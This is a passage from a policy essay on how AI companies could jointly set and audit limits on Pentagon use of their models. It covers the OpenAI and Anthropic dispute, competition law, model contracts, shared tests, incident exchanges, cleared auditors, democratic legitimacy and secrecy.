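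OpenAI kept the red lines but accepted weaker wording. According to Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026), the first version of the deal didn't explicitly forbid collecting Americans' publicly available information, a prohibition Anthropic considered crucial. Competition between suppliers can weaken a limit in this way while every company truthfully says it still has one. OpenAI partly strengthened the wording with its amendment of 2 March.

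The game does not predict OpenAI's support for Anthropic, its rival. OpenAI said in its statement on the deal that it had told the government Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk. It also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. A company that cared only about taking Anthropic's contract would have had no reason to do either.

Self-interest could still explain the objection, since the government could later use the same power against OpenAI. OpenAI also had its contract by the time it objected, so it risked little. The request for equal terms is more interesting because it amounts to asking for a buyer's rule, which would solve the problem in the game. However, if every company signed the same weak clause, the limit would still be weak even though none would undercut the others.

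The game has two players, but the Pentagon had at least four suppliers to choose from, and by May it had agreed terms with eight companies for classified systems. Each additional supplier makes it more likely that one will drop the limit. The companies' behaviour suggests they can unite against punishment of a supplier much more easily than behind a particular limit.

### What competition law allows

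US competition law bans many agreements between competitors, even those with a worthy purpose. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. In the 1980s, lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C., agreed to take no new cases until the city raised their fees. The Court ruled in 1990 that this was an illegal boycott.

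A pact between AI companies to refuse mass-surveillance work would differ from a pact to demand higher pay, and a court might accept it. But few company lawyers would want to test this in court, because the customer they were refusing would be the government, which also enforces the law.

Companies can work together in some ways with less risk under competition law. They may jointly lobby Congress for a ban, and they can usually write voluntary standards. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and protects participants from many competition claims.

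### Five joint products

| Product | Who must take part | Competition law | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common definitions | AI companies, campaigners, military lawyers | Low risk if each company decides whether to use them | No classified facts needed |
| Model contract terms | AI companies, cloud hosts, system builders such as Palantir, the Pentagon | Optional terms are fairly safe, but a pact to refuse all others is risky | The wording can be public |
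| Shared test methods | AI companies, military testers, outside researchers | Low risk if small companies can use them too | Publish the method, keep some questions back |
| Confidential incident exchange | AI companies, system builders, military units, a neutral host | Share faults, never prices or bids | The host removes places and missions |
| Cleared independent auditors | The Pentagon, AI companies, auditors whom neither controls | Low risk | The main obstacle |

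Common definitions are the easiest place to start because companies and civil society can agree on them without the government's permission. A first version could set out ten short cases, such as a search for people who attend anti-war meetings, or a drone that looks for a second truck while its signal is jammed. Each company would say publicly whether its terms allow each case. Civil society groups could choose half of the cases so that the companies couldn't avoid the awkward ones. The answers would show whether “human oversight” and “human responsibility” lead to different results, and rivals and staff would know where each company stands.

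Model contract terms would matter more, but they need the Pentagon's participation as the buyer. Its planned working group could draft them, though OpenAI's description of the group doesn't mention campaigners. A first version could ban the use of purchased data to profile Americans. It could also include dated references to the rules and notice when they change, which a supplier should ask for even when negotiating alone. The terms should also specify whether limits on a model still apply when the Pentagon's contractors use it. Emil Michael asked on CNBC in November who is in the department's supply chain “besides weapons developers”. If an arms maker may use a model to check invoices but not to design a warhead, the contract should specify that.

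The signatories of the White House accord agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which is a start towards shared test methods. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement doesn't prescribe a single testing method. The companies could begin with one military task, such as summarising intelligence reports, and measure how often a model leaves out a fact that should have stopped a strike. Officers would do the same task under the same time limit to provide the human baseline that most tests lack. Campaigners could add test cases about clinics, schools and people who are surrendering.

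An incident exchange would let companies protect their users from faults that other companies have found. It could build on a 2025 agreement among the Frontier Model Forum's members to share information about flaws and threats in frontier models. A first military version could use a one-page form that records the model version, the task, the fault, how somebody noticed it and what fixed it. A report that "the model treated a seven-year-old photograph as current" would show other users what to check without identifying the target.

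Companies may hesitate to submit such reports for fear that an honest one would become evidence against them. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a Trump-aligned think tank supported the Pentagon in court by citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier models pose. The exchange would therefore need a legal promise that the government won't use a report to punish the company that sent it, except for deliberate wrongdoing.

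Auditors with security clearances would do the most to show whether a limit is being followed, but they would also be the hardest to arrange. On 18 September more than 100 AI experts set out minimum conditions for outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, according to International Business Times' *More Than 100 AI Experts Sign a Letter* (2026). Similar conditions could apply on classified networks, but only if the Pentagon agreed. A pilot could send five auditors to two military offices for six months to check whether the offices' use of AI complied with the contract.

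Auditors couldn't rely on a random sample, because finding no breaches in 300 requests would still be consistent with about 10,000 breaches per million requests. They should first check the requests most likely to involve a breach, such as those that contain many locations inside the United States. Even then, a clean audit would reduce suspicion but wouldn't prove that no breach had occurred.

### Whether to take part at all

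Some campaigners would refuse to help with most of this. The June statement argues that “no technical or procedural fixes” can currently prevent the deadly consequences of AI-accelerated warfare. On that view, a shared test or a model contract makes an unacceptable business look respectable, and companies will cite the campaigners' involvement when someone objects.

People who favour engagement reply that armed forces already have the software and will keep it, and that a group that stays away can't get a clinic added to the test cases. This argument is stronger for work on test methods, which could prevent a mistake next month, than for a general statement of principles that might change nothing.

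The two camps might still both support a rule that a company shouldn't supply a classified network unless an independent inspector can check how the military uses its technology. The June statement says that companies must not enter contracts where they can't meaningfully prevent or reduce the risk of abuses. Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026) reports that Google employees objected in April that classified work would stop them from knowing how the military used their technology. Supporters of engagement would expect the Pentagon to accept the rule eventually, while those who want companies to abstain would expect it to refuse. If it refused, the companies would have to leave.

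### Whether a coalition may limit an elected government

Michael's complaint that supplier limits are undemocratic becomes stronger when suppliers act together. If one company refuses a use, the government can buy from another, but if every capable supplier refuses, a few chief executives have in effect banned something the law allows. So the agreements that would hold best in the two-company game are also the hardest to justify.

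Defenders of collective limits can point to medicine. Under the American Medical Association's code of ethics, doctors must not take part in executions, even in states whose voters support the death penalty. By 2016, according to campaigners, every approved manufacturer had also barred sales of its drugs for lethal injection. But states continued to carry out executions. Some passed laws to hide their suppliers, others bought from small pharmacies, and Alabama began using nitrogen gas in 2024.

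That history should worry both sides, because private limits made a lawful policy harder to carry out but also pushed it towards secrecy and less-tested methods. An army that lost access to the best models might likewise build a worse one and disclose even less about it.

A coalition could make its limits easier to defend by letting Congress end them. The companies could publish the limit and their reasons for it, ask Congress to decide, and agree to drop the collective limit if Congress votes to allow the use with safeguards. Elected politicians would then have the final word on the collective limit, but any individual company or engineer could keep refusing. This would also answer part of Michael's complaint, since the limit would bind the government only until Congress acted.

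### Whether limits help rivals abroad

The competition from China is real. During the dispute, the Council on Foreign Relations counted five major Chinese models released within a month, most of them cheap and easy to adapt. A foreign army can use them without an American company's permission.

How much an American limit helps a foreign military depends on the use. Refusing to profile Americans who attend political meetings gives it almost nothing. Refusing to let a model run autonomous weapons could help it more, if its drones can fight through jamming and American ones can't. But a small, specialised program can already guide a drone for the last few seconds, so keeping frontier models out may make only a modest difference. The Pentagon's case would be much more convincing if it named a mission that it could not carry out because of a supplier's limit.

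Punishing a supplier can also help rivals. Google and OpenAI employees warned in their brief that the action against Anthropic would damage American competitiveness. The dispute kept Claude, with its limits, out of most military work, and also took it away from civilian agencies that had no plans to build weapons.

### Whether campaigners can judge systems they cannot see

Campaigners can judge a good deal without security clearance by reading contract wording, interviewing survivors and comparing the number of strikes with the number of civilian deaths. They can't measure Maven's error rate from the outside, and should be careful about claiming to know it. The same is true of most company employees, and of executives who defend a classified deployment they can't inspect. When The Intercept reported on OpenAI's promises about its contract in March, it told readers not to expect any proof.

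Secrecy also makes bad arguments for the systems hard to challenge. An official who says that AI saves civilian lives relies on records that critics can't check. It would be unfair to dismiss the critics for lacking those records while accepting the official's word.

Campaign groups could nominate one or two experts with security clearance to the audit team. British courts use a similar arrangement in some national security cases, where a cleared lawyer represents a person who isn't allowed to see the evidence. Once the lawyer has seen the secret material, the two can hardly discuss the case. Campaigners would have the same difficulty, because their expert couldn't describe individual strikes to them. The audit agreement should at least let the expert say in public whether the auditors received every record they requested.
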